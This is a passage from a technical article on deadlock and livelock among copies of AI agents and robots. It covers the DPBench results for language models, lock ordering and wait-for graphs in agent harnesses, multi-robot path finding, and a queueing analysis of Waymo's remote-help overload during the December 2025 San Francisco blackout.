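3. If the other fork is free, take it, eat, and put both down.
4. If it is not free, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

Step 4 prevents anyone from holding one fork while waiting for the other, but without the coin, all five could still take the left fork, find the right one gone, put the left one down and start again, forever. With the coin, if they all act in step, the chance that all five choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16 per round, so the pattern soon breaks.

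The algorithm guarantees that whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats with probability 1. An endless run of matching tosses is possible but has probability zero. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who has seen every past toss decides who moves next. Lynch, Saias and Segala later showed in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* that if every philosopher acts at least once per unit of time, someone eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8, and the expected wait is at most 63 units. These are worst-case bounds, so typical waits may be much shorter.

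The guarantee applies to the table as a whole, so an unlucky schedule can still starve every philosopher but one. Lehmann and Rabin fix this with a "courteous" version in which a philosopher who has eaten more recently gives way to a hungry neighbour. The algorithm also depends on the philosophers sitting in a ring. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that it fails when philosophers share forks in arbitrary patterns, which is how software agents usually share files and services. The paper repairs the algorithm with random priorities.

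Copies of one agent are about as close to identical philosophers as real systems get, so the impossibility result applies even to a better model if its copies are deterministic, symmetric and fully distributed. A fleet design has to break one of those conditions by using a random draw, numbering the copies or resources, or adding a central process.

As in the corridor, a model's own sampling may favor one side. If each copy chooses left 95% of the time, all five choose the same side in 77% of rounds, compared with 6% when both sides are equally likely. Having the harness make the random choice is safer than asking the model to choose randomly.

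### Five language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari's DPBench, in which random play deadlocked less often than any model, tests how copies behave when nobody gives them a rule. At each of an episode's 30 timesteps, a copy sees its own two forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release or wait. A copy that holds both forks eats automatically and returns them. If two copies grab the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it.

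When all five copies of a model acted at once without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. The researchers then changed one thing at a time with Gemini, the worst performer. The meal counts below are episode totals calculated from their rates per timestep.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simultaneous moves | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
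|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 90% | 4 |
| Prompt that states the rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 4 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 17 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 16 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 85% | 4 |
| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90% | 8 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 5% | 18 |
| Prompt to delay at random | 0% | 8 |
| Prompt with an asymmetric grab order | 0% | 22 |
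| Ten philosophers, default prompt | 10% | 33 |

One round of messages probably fails because the copies all announce their plans at the same time and can't revise them. With three rounds, they can settle on different moves, though Gemini carried out its stated intention only 76% of the time. The extra rounds also require four to five times as many model calls.

Preventing deadlock does not guarantee that the group eats much. The random-delay prompt eliminated deadlock, but the group ate about as much as under random play, which produced nine meals. The asymmetric grab order produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition but distributed them least evenly.

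When the philosophers moved in turn instead, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and random play had no deadlocks, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of episodes and Grok in 25%. Claude deadlocked because it waited too much. In its deadlocked episodes, waits made up about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% of Gemini's in episodes without deadlock. The Claude copies alternated between waiting and trying to pick up forks they couldn't get, and none released a fork before time ran out.

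### What the DPBench numbers measure

The benchmark defines deadlock more loosely than usual. It counts a deadlock whenever a timestep ends with every fork taken and no philosopher holding two, even though any philosopher could release a fork on the next move. A single blocked timestep late in a productive episode therefore counts the same as an episode that is stuck from the start. This explains how Grok "deadlocked" in 70% of simultaneous episodes and Claude in 55%, yet each averaged 13 or 14 meals, well above random play.

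An episode is also supposed to count as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals, but the turn-taking results don't fit that rule. GPT-5.2 averaged between three and four meals for the whole table, too few for all five philosophers to eat, yet scored 0% deadlock. Gemini also scored 0%, with fewer than two meals, while Claude averaged slightly more meals than Gemini and scored 60%. The turn-taking deadlock rates are therefore a poor guide to which model coordinates better.

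Each condition had only 20 or 30 episodes. Seeing no deadlocks in 20 episodes is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%, and the confidence intervals for the deadlock rates of GPT-5.2 (11% to 47%) and random play (5% to 30%) overlap. The large effects on Gemini, such as a change from 90% to 0%, are much too large to be explained by sampling noise.

The paper's "resource ordering" prompt is a parity rule in which even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. This prevents deadlock on a ring, because deadlock would require every philosopher to be holding the fork on the same side. The rule amounts to one particular numbering of the forks. But the prompt specified which fork each copy should take first and relied on the ring layout, so the 0% deadlock rate shows that Gemini can follow a simple instruction. It doesn't show whether a model would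 keep to a numbered list of forty files and services in the middle of a long task.

Both the protocol and the model affect whether copies coordinate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines this, not the model's capability, and their Gemini results show that a protocol can make up for a model's weak performance. But they tested the prompts and extra message rounds only on Gemini, and under one identical protocol the five models ranged from 25% to 90%. The gain from ten philosophers is not a reason to enlarge a fleet, because a deadlock on a ring has to include everyone, which gets less likely as the ring grows, while in most software two copies are enough to deadlock.

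The models in DPBench are now about a year old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from other tasks. On Wang's circular track, described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 was far more likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to change its answer when blocked, so newer models still differ. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on nine coordination problems and found that neither greater capability nor more reasoning reliably improved coordination.

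Asking copies to predict one another worked less well for Yuan and colleagues than it did in DPBench. When several targets looked equally good, a copy was as unsure of its twin's choice as of its own. The DPBench prompt may have worked better because it also advised copies to wait if everyone seemed likely to grab a resource.

### Refusing risky requests or breaking deadlocks afterwards

There are two ways to deal with deadlock besides prevention. The first is avoidance, in which each copy declares the most it could need, and the harness grants a request only if all the copies could still finish afterwards. Dijkstra's version is called the banker's algorithm. Suppose a fleet has ten test machines. Copy A holds four and may need eight, and copy B holds three and may need six, which leaves three free. This is safe because B can take the three, finish and return all six, and A can then finish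 too. If A now asks for one more machine, the harness should refuse, because granting it would leave two free while each copy might still need three.

Avoidance is rare in practice. According to a University of Virginia page on the subject, its author knows of no modern software that uses the banker's algorithm. The algorithm suits language-model agents even less, because an agent that plans as it goes can't give a useful maximum in advance for the resources it will need.

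The other approach lets deadlocks happen and then breaks them. The harness keeps a wait-for graph, with a point for each copy and an arrow from each waiting copy to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, those copies are deadlocked. Where resources are interchangeable, as with the test machines, a loop shows only a possible deadlock, because a copy outside it may return a machine. *SyncPlan* (2026), a planning system for teams of agents, searches for loops at every frame and makes a new plan when it finds one.

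The harness then picks a victim, a copy that has to stop, release its locks and start again. Coffman and colleagues suggested choosing the copy that would be least disruptive to stop, based on how long its task has been running and perhaps on its priority.

Lyu and colleagues traced one such case second by second, using the two server-cluster agents from the previous section. Both agents began by reading widely, locking everything they read. Several agents can share a lock for reading, but an agent needs sole use of something to change it. After about 16 seconds, the repair agent tried to change a service that the other agent had read, and the other agent tried to add its trial copy to a list that the repair agent had read. The detector chose the second agent as the victim. That agent restarted and immediately had to wait for the repair agent's locks again. The result was correct, but it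 took 53 seconds, compared with 50 for running the agents one after the other.

Across the study's ten pairs of tasks, locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Ordinary work should produce fewer, but each one would be about as disruptive.

A database can roll back a victim's unfinished change before restarting it, but an agent may already have changed a live system. Lyu and colleagues therefore prepare an undo step before each change. Payments and emails can't be undone, so a harness should avoid choosing a copy that has just sent one. The same copy can also be chosen repeatedly. The researchers stopped a trial after five consecutive aborts and counted it as a failure. A production harness could instead raise a copy's priority each time it is chosen.

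For most fleets, acquiring resources in a fixed order is the better choice when the harness knows in advance which ones a copy will need. Loop detection can catch deadlocks in the remaining cases.

### Rules in the harness and rules in the prompt

Any of these rules can go into the prompt, where the copy has to remember it, or into the harness, which enforces it. A prompt is easy to change and, as DPBench shows, can have a very large effect. But Yang and colleagues call the guarantees of prompting limited and brittle, and note that managing locks demands far more of a model than letting the system do it. For example, some of Cursor's agents forgot to release locks despite repeated prompting.

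A fixed order is especially sensitive to lapses because a single copy that breaks it can cause a deadlock. If that copy holds resource 5 and asks for 2, while a copy following the order holds 2 and asks for 5, both are stuck. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of following the order throughout a job, a fleet of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one lapse. Copies that share a blind spot may also lapse in the same place, which makes a collision between them more likely.

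The harness can enforce the order with very little code. A copy sends one request listing everything it needs, and the harness sorts the list and takes the locks in ascending order, so the copy doesn't need to know that an order exists. If the copy later asks for a resource lower in the order than one it holds, the harness refuses the request and returns a list of what to release first. The prompt can still explain the order, which should reduce refusals.

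Agents can also deadlock while waiting for each other's messages, which requires separate protection. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent that asks another for an answer goes to sleep. If the other agent is also asleep, the request wakes it and cancels whatever it was waiting for. A circle of waiting agents can't form, because the request that would complete it wakes its recipient.

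*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) specifies the whole exchange in advance. In its example, two models assess a patient's notes separately, then swap verdicts until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. Each round, one model decides whether to continue and tells the other, so neither waits for a message that will never come. The guarantee covers the order of messages, but a model call that never returns would still block the exchange, so a harness also needs time limits.

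### Telling deadlock from livelock in the logs

Some remedies for deadlock, such as releasing everything and trying again, can turn it into livelock. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two numbers, *x* and *y*. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y* and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*, and the system notifies each agent whenever the other's number changes. If both numbers start at 8, both agents write 4. Each then learns that its input has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on without end. If either agent had gone first, the job would have been over in two steps.

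The researchers solve this by giving each agent a rank at launch and sending notifications only from lower ranks to higher. The lower-ranked agent halves its number once, and the higher-ranked agent corrects its own once and stops. The same ranks prevent deadlock, since no chain of dependence can lead back to its start. They are useful when nobody can number the resources in advance, because the harness always keeps track of which copies it has launched.

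Deadlock and livelock both first appear to an operator as tasks that don't finish. The state of the shared resources is a better guide to which one has occurred than how busy the copies look. Ordinary programs are usually said to go quiet in deadlock and stay busy in livelock, but a blocked language model may keep using tokens to check, retry and write about the delay. The Claude copies in DPBench looked active in this way while the forks stayed where they were.

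| Sign | Deadlock | Livelock | One slow copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | None, or the same request failing repeatedly | High, with many successful actions | One copy works while others wait |
| Locks | The same holders throughout | Change hands often, if the copies use locks | The same holder, which is still working |
| Shared data | Stops changing | Copies keep rewriting the same few items | Changes again when the copy finishes |
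| Chain of waits | Leads back to its start | Forms no lasting loop | Ends at the working copy |
| First response | Stop one copy and undo its changes | Rank the copies or add random delays | Wait, up to a time limit |

To tell these apart, the harness has to record every request, grant and release with the time, the copy and the resource. Many systems log only the grants. In the server-cluster case, such a log would show both agents taking their read locks but omit the two requests that completed the circular wait, so the deadlock would look the same as two agents thinking.

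## Routing robots and vehicles so that they do not block each other

A stuck software agent can release its locks and start again, but a robot can leave the floor space it occupies only by moving to another space. A robot or car that stops in traffic therefore holds one resource while it waits for the next, which is one of the four conditions for deadlock. When two robots meet head-on in an aisle, each occupies the space the other needs, so neither can proceed unless one of them has somewhere else to go.

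The usual way to keep robots from blocking each other is to plan all their routes together, a task called multi-agent path finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard definition. The floor is a graph, a set of cells with links between neighbouring ones. Each robot has a start cell and a goal cell, and at each time step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits.

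Let πᵢ(*t*) be the cell that robot *i* occupies at step *t*. Most planners rule out two kinds of conflict:

- In a vertex conflict, two robots are in one cell at the same time, so πᵢ(*t*) = πⱼ(*t*).
- In a swap conflict, which many papers call an edge conflict, two neighbours trade places and would have to drive through each other, so πᵢ(*t* + 1) = πⱼ(*t*) and πⱼ(*t* + 1) = πᵢ(*t*).

Planners compare the remaining plans by one of two measures. If robot *i* reaches its goal at step *Tᵢ* and stays there, the sum of costs is Σ*Tᵢ*, the total travel time including waits. The makespan is max *Tᵢ*, the time of the last arrival.

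The two measures can favour different plans. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) describes three robots on a loop that must all go round the same way. When one stretch of the loop is ten steps long, the clockwise plan finishes at step 11 with a total of 23, and the anticlockwise plan finishes at step 14 with a total of 22. A warehouse that can't ship an order until every item has arrived should choose the clockwise plan.

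### Why large fleets do without the best plan

Yu and LaValle, extending a proof from 2013, show that finding the best plan is NP-hard by either measure. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly, and nobody has found one. Finding some valid plan is much easier, and Yu and LaValle call that problem largely solved.

The difficulty comes from two-way traffic. In the proof, each robot driving one way has to choose between two parallel lanes, and its choice closes that lane to robots coming the other way. Deciding whether every robot can arrive without waiting is then equivalent to checking whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, a standard hard problem. The number of possible joint moves also grows quickly with the number of robots. On a grid, each robot has up to five options per step (four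 directions or waiting), so 20 robots have up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint moves from a single position.

Operators of large fleets therefore accept plans that are good but not optimal, or change the floor layout to make planning easier. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (Yu, 2015) shows that finding an optimal plan stays hard even on flat maps whose links never cross. Yu recommends keeping opposing traffic apart with highways and raised crossings.

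Planning is also easier when the robots are interchangeable, so that any robot can go to any goal. A planner can then find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Two identical robots that meet in an aisle can swap destinations and turn round. This suits empty robots on their way to collect something, but robots carrying different loads can't swap so easily. Yu and LaValle find that some versions of the problem become hard again with just two groups of interchangeable robots.

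### Two robots, one corridor and one bay

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a side bay opens off cell 3. Robot A has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. They can pass only if one pulls into the bay.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | 3 | bay | 3 | 2 | 1 |

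This plan has a sum of costs of 5 + 6 = 11, the lowest possible. Driving straight through takes each robot four steps and the detour into the bay adds two, so the total is at least 10. It can't be exactly 10, because then neither robot could wait, and they would meet in cell 3 at step 2.

Priority planning is the simplest method. The planner ranks the robots, gives the top one its shortest path, and then finds each of the others a path that avoids those already fixed. In this corridor it fails whichever robot is ranked first. If A is first, it drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at step 2. B would have to be in the bay by then, but it can't reach cell 3, let alone the bay, before step 2. If B is first, A has the same problem. The robots can pass only if the higher-ranked one waits for the lower-ranked one, and the planner never adds such a wait.

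If B starts in cell 4 instead, it reaches the bay just in time, so the method works when A comes first but still fails when B does. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of solvable problems for which every order fails, and of others for which only one order works. Even so, the method is popular. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) argues that it is fast for the same reason that it can fail, which is that the planner never revises a finished path.

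Conflict-based search does revise earlier paths. The algorithm, described in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015), starts by giving every robot its shortest path as if it were alone. In the corridor, these paths take 4 + 4 = 8 steps in total and put both robots in cell 3 at step 2. Only one robot can be there at a time, so the search splits into two branches. One bars A from cell 3 at step 2, the other bars B, and each branch finds a new path only for the robot it restricts.

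In the first branch, A waits for one step, which raises the total to 9 and leads to a new conflict, a swap between cells 2 and 3, so the search splits again. It always continues from the branch with the lowest total, and a branch's total is never higher than that of the best valid plan it still allows. When the branch with the lowest total has no conflicts left, its plan is therefore the best one. In the corridor, the search rules out every total below 11 and then returns a plan such as the one in the table.

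Conflict-based search works well at bottlenecks, where a few restrictions resolve the conflicts. It works badly in open areas, where robots have many equally short paths that all conflict. In one small example from Sharon and colleagues, it examined 54 states, whereas a search over the joint positions of both robots examined eight.

Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, plan only one step ahead. Their method, PIBT, repeats this procedure at every step:

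1. Raise the priority of each robot that has not reached its goal by one, and reset the priority of each robot that has. Every robot's starting value is a different fraction between 0 and 1, so no two ever tie.
2. In order of priority, let each robot reserve the cell nearest its goal that nobody has reserved, among its own cell and the neighbouring ones.
3. If a robot that has not yet chosen is standing there, make it choose next, with the priority of the robot behind it. It may not swap places with that robot.
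4. If the robot in the way has nowhere to go, it stays where it is, and the robot behind it tries its next-best cell.

PIBT also gets stuck in the corridor. Suppose A has the higher starting value. After two steps, A is in cell 3 and B is waiting in cell 4. A then reserves cell 4, and B has to back into cell 5. At the next step A reserves cell 5, but B has nowhere left to go, so both stay where they are. Their priorities rise at the same rate, so A stays ahead of B and this repeats at every later step. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) says PIBT can't resolve dead ends because this order never changes, and proposes temporary priorities as a remedy.

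Changing the floor layout also solves the problem. Suppose the operator closes the bay and adds a sixth cell that joins the two ends into a loop. A reaches its goal through the new cell in two steps and pushes B back by one. B then goes round the other way and arrives at step 5.

| Method | Guarantee | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Priority planning | Finds a plan in any order if each robot can wait at its start and goal without blocking anyone | Elsewhere, may find nothing even though a plan exists |
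| Conflict-based search | Finds the cheapest plan if any plan exists | Work can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts, and the search never ends if no plan exists |
| PIBT | Every robot reaches its goal at some point if every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop | Robots may not all be at their goals at the same time, and routes can be far from the best |

A warehouse designer can meet the conditions for priority planning and PIBT by keeping parking places out of the aisles and avoiding dead ends. Because the robot with the highest priority can always advance along a loop, PIBT provably brings every robot to its destination within *d* × *N* steps, where *N* is the number of robots and *d* is the longest distance between any two cells. In practice the method is much quicker than that limit suggests. On a map with about 43,000 cells, an ordinary laptop planned routes for 1,000 robots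 in at most five seconds, and the average travel time was less than 1.5 times the optimum.

The guarantee also depends on each robot leaving its cell as soon as another pushes it. A robot that has to turn first is still there one step later, so *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) adapts PIBT for robots that turn on the spot.

### When a robot runs late

The plan in the corridor table has no conflicts, but it can still end in deadlock. Suppose B starts two steps late and A keeps to its timetable. At step 3, A is in cell 3, in front of the bay, and B has only reached cell 4. Each now needs to enter the other's cell. Their sensors stop them from colliding, but neither timetable includes a reverse move, so they stay there.

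The remedy is to have the robots follow the plan's order but not its timing. In the plan, B passes through cell 3 first, then A, then B again on its way out of the bay. If A may enter cell 3 only after B has moved into the bay, A waits in cell 2 for as long as B needs. Su, Veerapaneni and Li (2024), in *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph*, explain how earlier researchers generalized this by recording the order in which robots pass through every cell and making the robots keep to it.

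*Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019), a project with Amazon Robotics, applies the rule to actions such as moving, turning and lifting a shelf. A robot starts an action only when the actions it depends on are complete, so it enters a cell only after the previous robot has completely left. Robots must report each finished action but not their position at every moment.

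This prevents deadlock for much the same reason that numbering locks does. A move waits only for moves that the plan schedules earlier or in the same step. If the waits formed a circle, all the moves in it would have to be in one step, with each robot entering the cell that the next one is leaving. This happens when four robots rotate around a square of four cells. Real robots can't time such a rotation precisely enough, so Hönig and colleagues have the planner rule it out. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that if a plan has no vertex, swap or rotation conflicts, the robots can carry it out safely despite any finite delay.

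If a robot breaks down permanently, every robot that has to cross after it waits forever. The harness therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats the broken robot as an obstacle and plans again. Similarly, in Hönig and colleagues' system, a robot that detects a fallen item blocking an aisle stops, clears its queue of commands and notifies the planner.

Keeping strictly to the order also makes robots wait needlessly when another robot is late for a crossing where either order would be safe. Su and colleagues find such crossings in advance and let whichever robot arrives first go first. This cut unnecessary waits by 8–20%. They constructed a case in which the change slows the fleet, but this never happened in 3,900 simulations.

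### When more robots deliver less

In a working warehouse, each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its previous one, and the operator cares mainly about throughput, the total deliveries per hour. If each of *N* robots makes *q*(*N*) deliveries an hour, throughput is *N* × *q*(*N*). Each extra robot adds its own deliveries but slows the others a little.

Suppose *q*(*N*) = 30 − 0.1*N*. Then 100 robots make 20 deliveries an hour each, or 2,000 in total, and 150 robots make 15 each, or 2,250. But 200 robots make only 10 each, or 2,000, so adding the last 50 reduces output by 250 deliveries an hour. A real curve won't be this regular, but throughput falls whenever adding 1% more robots lowers the deliveries per robot by more than 1%.

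Simulations show the same effect. *Enhancing Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Cache Mechanism* (2025) tests warehouses that keep some goods in small stores, called caches, to shorten many trips. In the baseline, throughput fell at 256 robots under one pattern of orders. The caches also helped less as the number of robots grew, and the paper suggests congestion as a likely reason.

The number of robots at the peak depends on the layout, the orders and the planner. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) reports good results with up to 1,000 simulated robots, which filled 38.9% of the empty cells. Its planner resolves collisions only within a limited time ahead and replans regularly, because new goals would soon make a longer plan out of date.

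Planners that look only one step ahead perform less well in crowded conditions. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) compares planners on warehouse layouts from Amazon and Symbotic. On the Amazon layout, PIBT, one such planner, was the fastest to compute but had clearly lower throughput than the paper's method, which learns the order in which to plan the robots. On the Symbotic layout, the strongest conventional planner matched the learned one at first but lost much of its performance as the floor became more crowded. Operators should therefore test planners at the density their fleet will reach.

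Which robot gets which job also affects congestion. *GRAND* (2025) improves on the winning entry from the League of Robot Runners, a competition in coordinating large robot fleets, mainly by assigning jobs better. Throughput rose by about 10% on two medium-sized maps and by 4.3% on the largest. Sending the nearest free robot did not give the highest throughput. In a test with 200 robots, they took an average of 24 seconds to reach a job under the method that completed the most jobs, and 10.2 seconds under another that completed about 5% fewer.

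*GRAND* measures congestion by counting how often the planner can't give a robot its preferred move. On one map, better assignment cut the total count by 20% and the peak by 23%. The same count would be a useful warning sign during operation, since forced detours can become more frequent while total throughput is still rising.

Robots that all compute the shortest path on the same map tend to crowd into the same aisles. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) describes several ways to spread them out. One adds a penalty to cells that other robots' paths already use, so that paths planned later are more likely to go through emptier aisles. The paper's own method adds up the robots' individual shortest paths to estimate where a layout will jam, without simulating the traffic.

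One-way aisles are a simpler measure, similar to the "keep right" convention for two robots in a wide corridor. Li and Sun (2023), in *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, encouraged robots to travel in the same direction along each aisle. This greatly reduced deadlocks and rerouting in dense fleets and made planning faster. Trips became longer, which lowered throughput, but the loss was less noticeable on larger maps. One-way aisles that form loops also work well with PIBT, because its guarantee holds on a one-way ring.

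### Robots and cars with the same policy and no planner

The methods described so far are easiest to run centrally, with information about every robot. Alternatively, each robot can run the same learned policy, a neural network that chooses the next move from what the robot can observe nearby. Okumura and colleagues note that learned methods can scale well but have no theoretical guarantees.

The symmetry principle explains one way they can fail. In the corridor with the bay, if A and B follow a deterministic policy that treats both directions alike, they reach cells 2 and 4 at the same time. Each sees a free cell ahead and another robot beyond it, so both wait, or both back away and return.

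How often these standoffs happen depends on how often two robots' views match. A third robot that only one of them can see may be enough to break the standoff, as it sometimes was on Wang's circular track. A quiet, symmetrical aisle may therefore produce longer standoffs than a busy one, and tests run only in heavy traffic could miss them.

Recording the crossing order can't end such a standoff, because robots that never get past each other leave no order to record. It does protect a learned policy from timing errors. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) used it to run a learned policy on eight small robots. The policy might send one robot into a cell just as another was due to leave it, and the recorded order made the incoming robot wait until the cell was empty.

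The robots need a random choice or a ranking to end the standoff. PIBT's ranking requires only exchanges between neighbours, so nearby robots could compare their numbers without a central planner. They also need a rule for backing out where the floor has dead ends, as the corridor example shows.

Driverless cars can meet the same problem at junctions. Under a common traffic rule, drivers who arrive at the same time give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each has a car on its right, so all four wait. Human drivers usually settle this when one waves another through or edges forward. Four copies of one driving system could all edge forward after the same pause, see the others move, and stop again. Pauses of random length would make them move at different times. Cars from one fleet could also compare serial numbers to decide which goes first, but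 that would not work if a human were driving one of the four.

Driverless taxis from the same operator have blocked each other. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith, who studies the regulation of automated driving, noticed in pictures of the jams that some taxis were blocking others, and reports having experienced the same thing in person. Pictures can't show how many cars were stuck for this reason.

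Part of the problem is that a car that can't decide how to continue may stop in its lane and ask for remote help. Stopping may be the cautious choice for that car, but it blocks every copy behind it. Smith has been pushing for industry definitions to set a minimum standard for the state in which such a car comes to rest, and suggests that a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, belongs in a lower category of automation.

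Smith also argues that clearing a jam may require freeing certain cars first, or several together, and that this is hard when the driving system and its remote help treat each car as independent. Suppose six taxis stand in line on a narrow street, all have asked for help, and only the front one has room to move. If each request takes two minutes and the front car asked last, a helper who answers the requests in order will spend ten minutes on cars that can't move, and the front car will move after twelve minutes instead of two.

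The wait-for graph used to detect software deadlocks would solve this. The operator's system would draw an arrow from each stopped car to the vehicle in its way, and the helpers would start with a car with no outgoing arrow. If the arrows form a loop around a junction, no such car exists, and a helper has to choose one car to reverse or pull aside. The helper may first have to move the cars behind it to make room.

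## Providing enough capacity for moments when every copy needs it

Answering the front taxi first clears a line of stopped cars sooner, but it doesn't give the helpers any more time, so the operator also has to decide how many helpers to employ. Operators usually plan for average demand plus a margin, which fails when one event makes every car need help at once. Software can run short of capacity in the same way, as when hundreds of Cursor's agents saturated a disk by compiling at the same time.

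Suppose a fleet has 829 cars, and each needs a helper for 30 seconds once an hour. Each car then needs help 1/120 of the time, so 829 ÷ 120 ≈ 6.9 helpers are busy on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of busy helpers has a standard deviation of about √6.9 ≈ 2.6. Fifteen helpers, roughly three standard deviations above the average, are enough about 99.8% of the time.

A fleet 100 times as large needs a much smaller margin relative to its average, because its ups and downs in demand largely cancel out. It keeps 691 helpers busy on average, with a standard deviation of 26, so about 770 are enough just as often. That is 11% above the average, whereas the smaller fleet needs more than twice its average.

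A common shock removes this advantage. If every car sends a request at the same moment, demand jumps to 120 times the average in either fleet, and the larger fleet has less spare capacity per car to meet it. Its operator may not see the danger, because demand on ordinary days becomes steadier as the fleet grows.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars faced such a shock in the San Francisco blackout, which Waymo (2026) described in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of its taxi service. The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

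| Time | Events in Waymo's filing |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | The first traffic lights fail, but for some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots |
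| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, though not necessarily all at once. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as a car halting for at least 120 seconds and being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest.

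Waymo cautions that not all the stops were related to dark traffic lights. Some may have been caused by heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving, or ordinary events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. The company also says that without an expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether the car needed the help it received. The total therefore counts stops of two minutes or more, whether or not a slow answer caused them.

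Most crossings went well. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The failure was emergent because a single car requesting confirmation would normally have received a prompt answer.

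At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials complained that stopped Waymo cars had hindered emergency services in at least three cases. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), one ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The summary also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but Waymo's filing counts stops, and one car can stop several times.

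The telephone line for emergency crews was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and in one case waited on hold for 53 minutes. Because of the blackout, the cars and the people trying to move them needed Waymo's staff in the same few hours. Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard".

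Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they ask less often. At the hearing, the company described extra training for its hotline staff and a system for sorting problems by urgency. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more operational capacity.

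### How a queue for help can stop half a fleet

The real staffing ratio is not public, so this example assumes 70 helpers, 30 seconds per request, and all 829 cars in the area at once. Together the helpers can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 14 requests arrive per minute and no queue forms.

During a blackout, each car drives for *T* minutes before it needs to ask again, then stands still for *W* minutes until it has its answer. The fleet therefore sends 829/(*T* + *W*) requests a minute. Once every helper is busy, that rate can't exceed 140, so

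*W* = 829/140 − *T*

If a car asks for help after every 3 minutes of driving, *W* = 5.9 − 3 = 2.9 minutes, including the 30 seconds the helper spends helping it.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Standstill per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14 | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
| 6 minutes | 128 | 0.5 minutes | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 0.9 minutes | 129 |
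| 3 minutes | 140 | 2.9 minutes | 409 |
| 1 minute | 140 | 4.9 minutes | 689 |

Requests can increase ninefold without making any car wait noticeably longer. Just beyond that point, all the helpers are busy, and every further increase leaves more cars standing. An operator therefore gets almost no warning from waiting times alone, but can see the problem coming by tracking how busy the helpers are.

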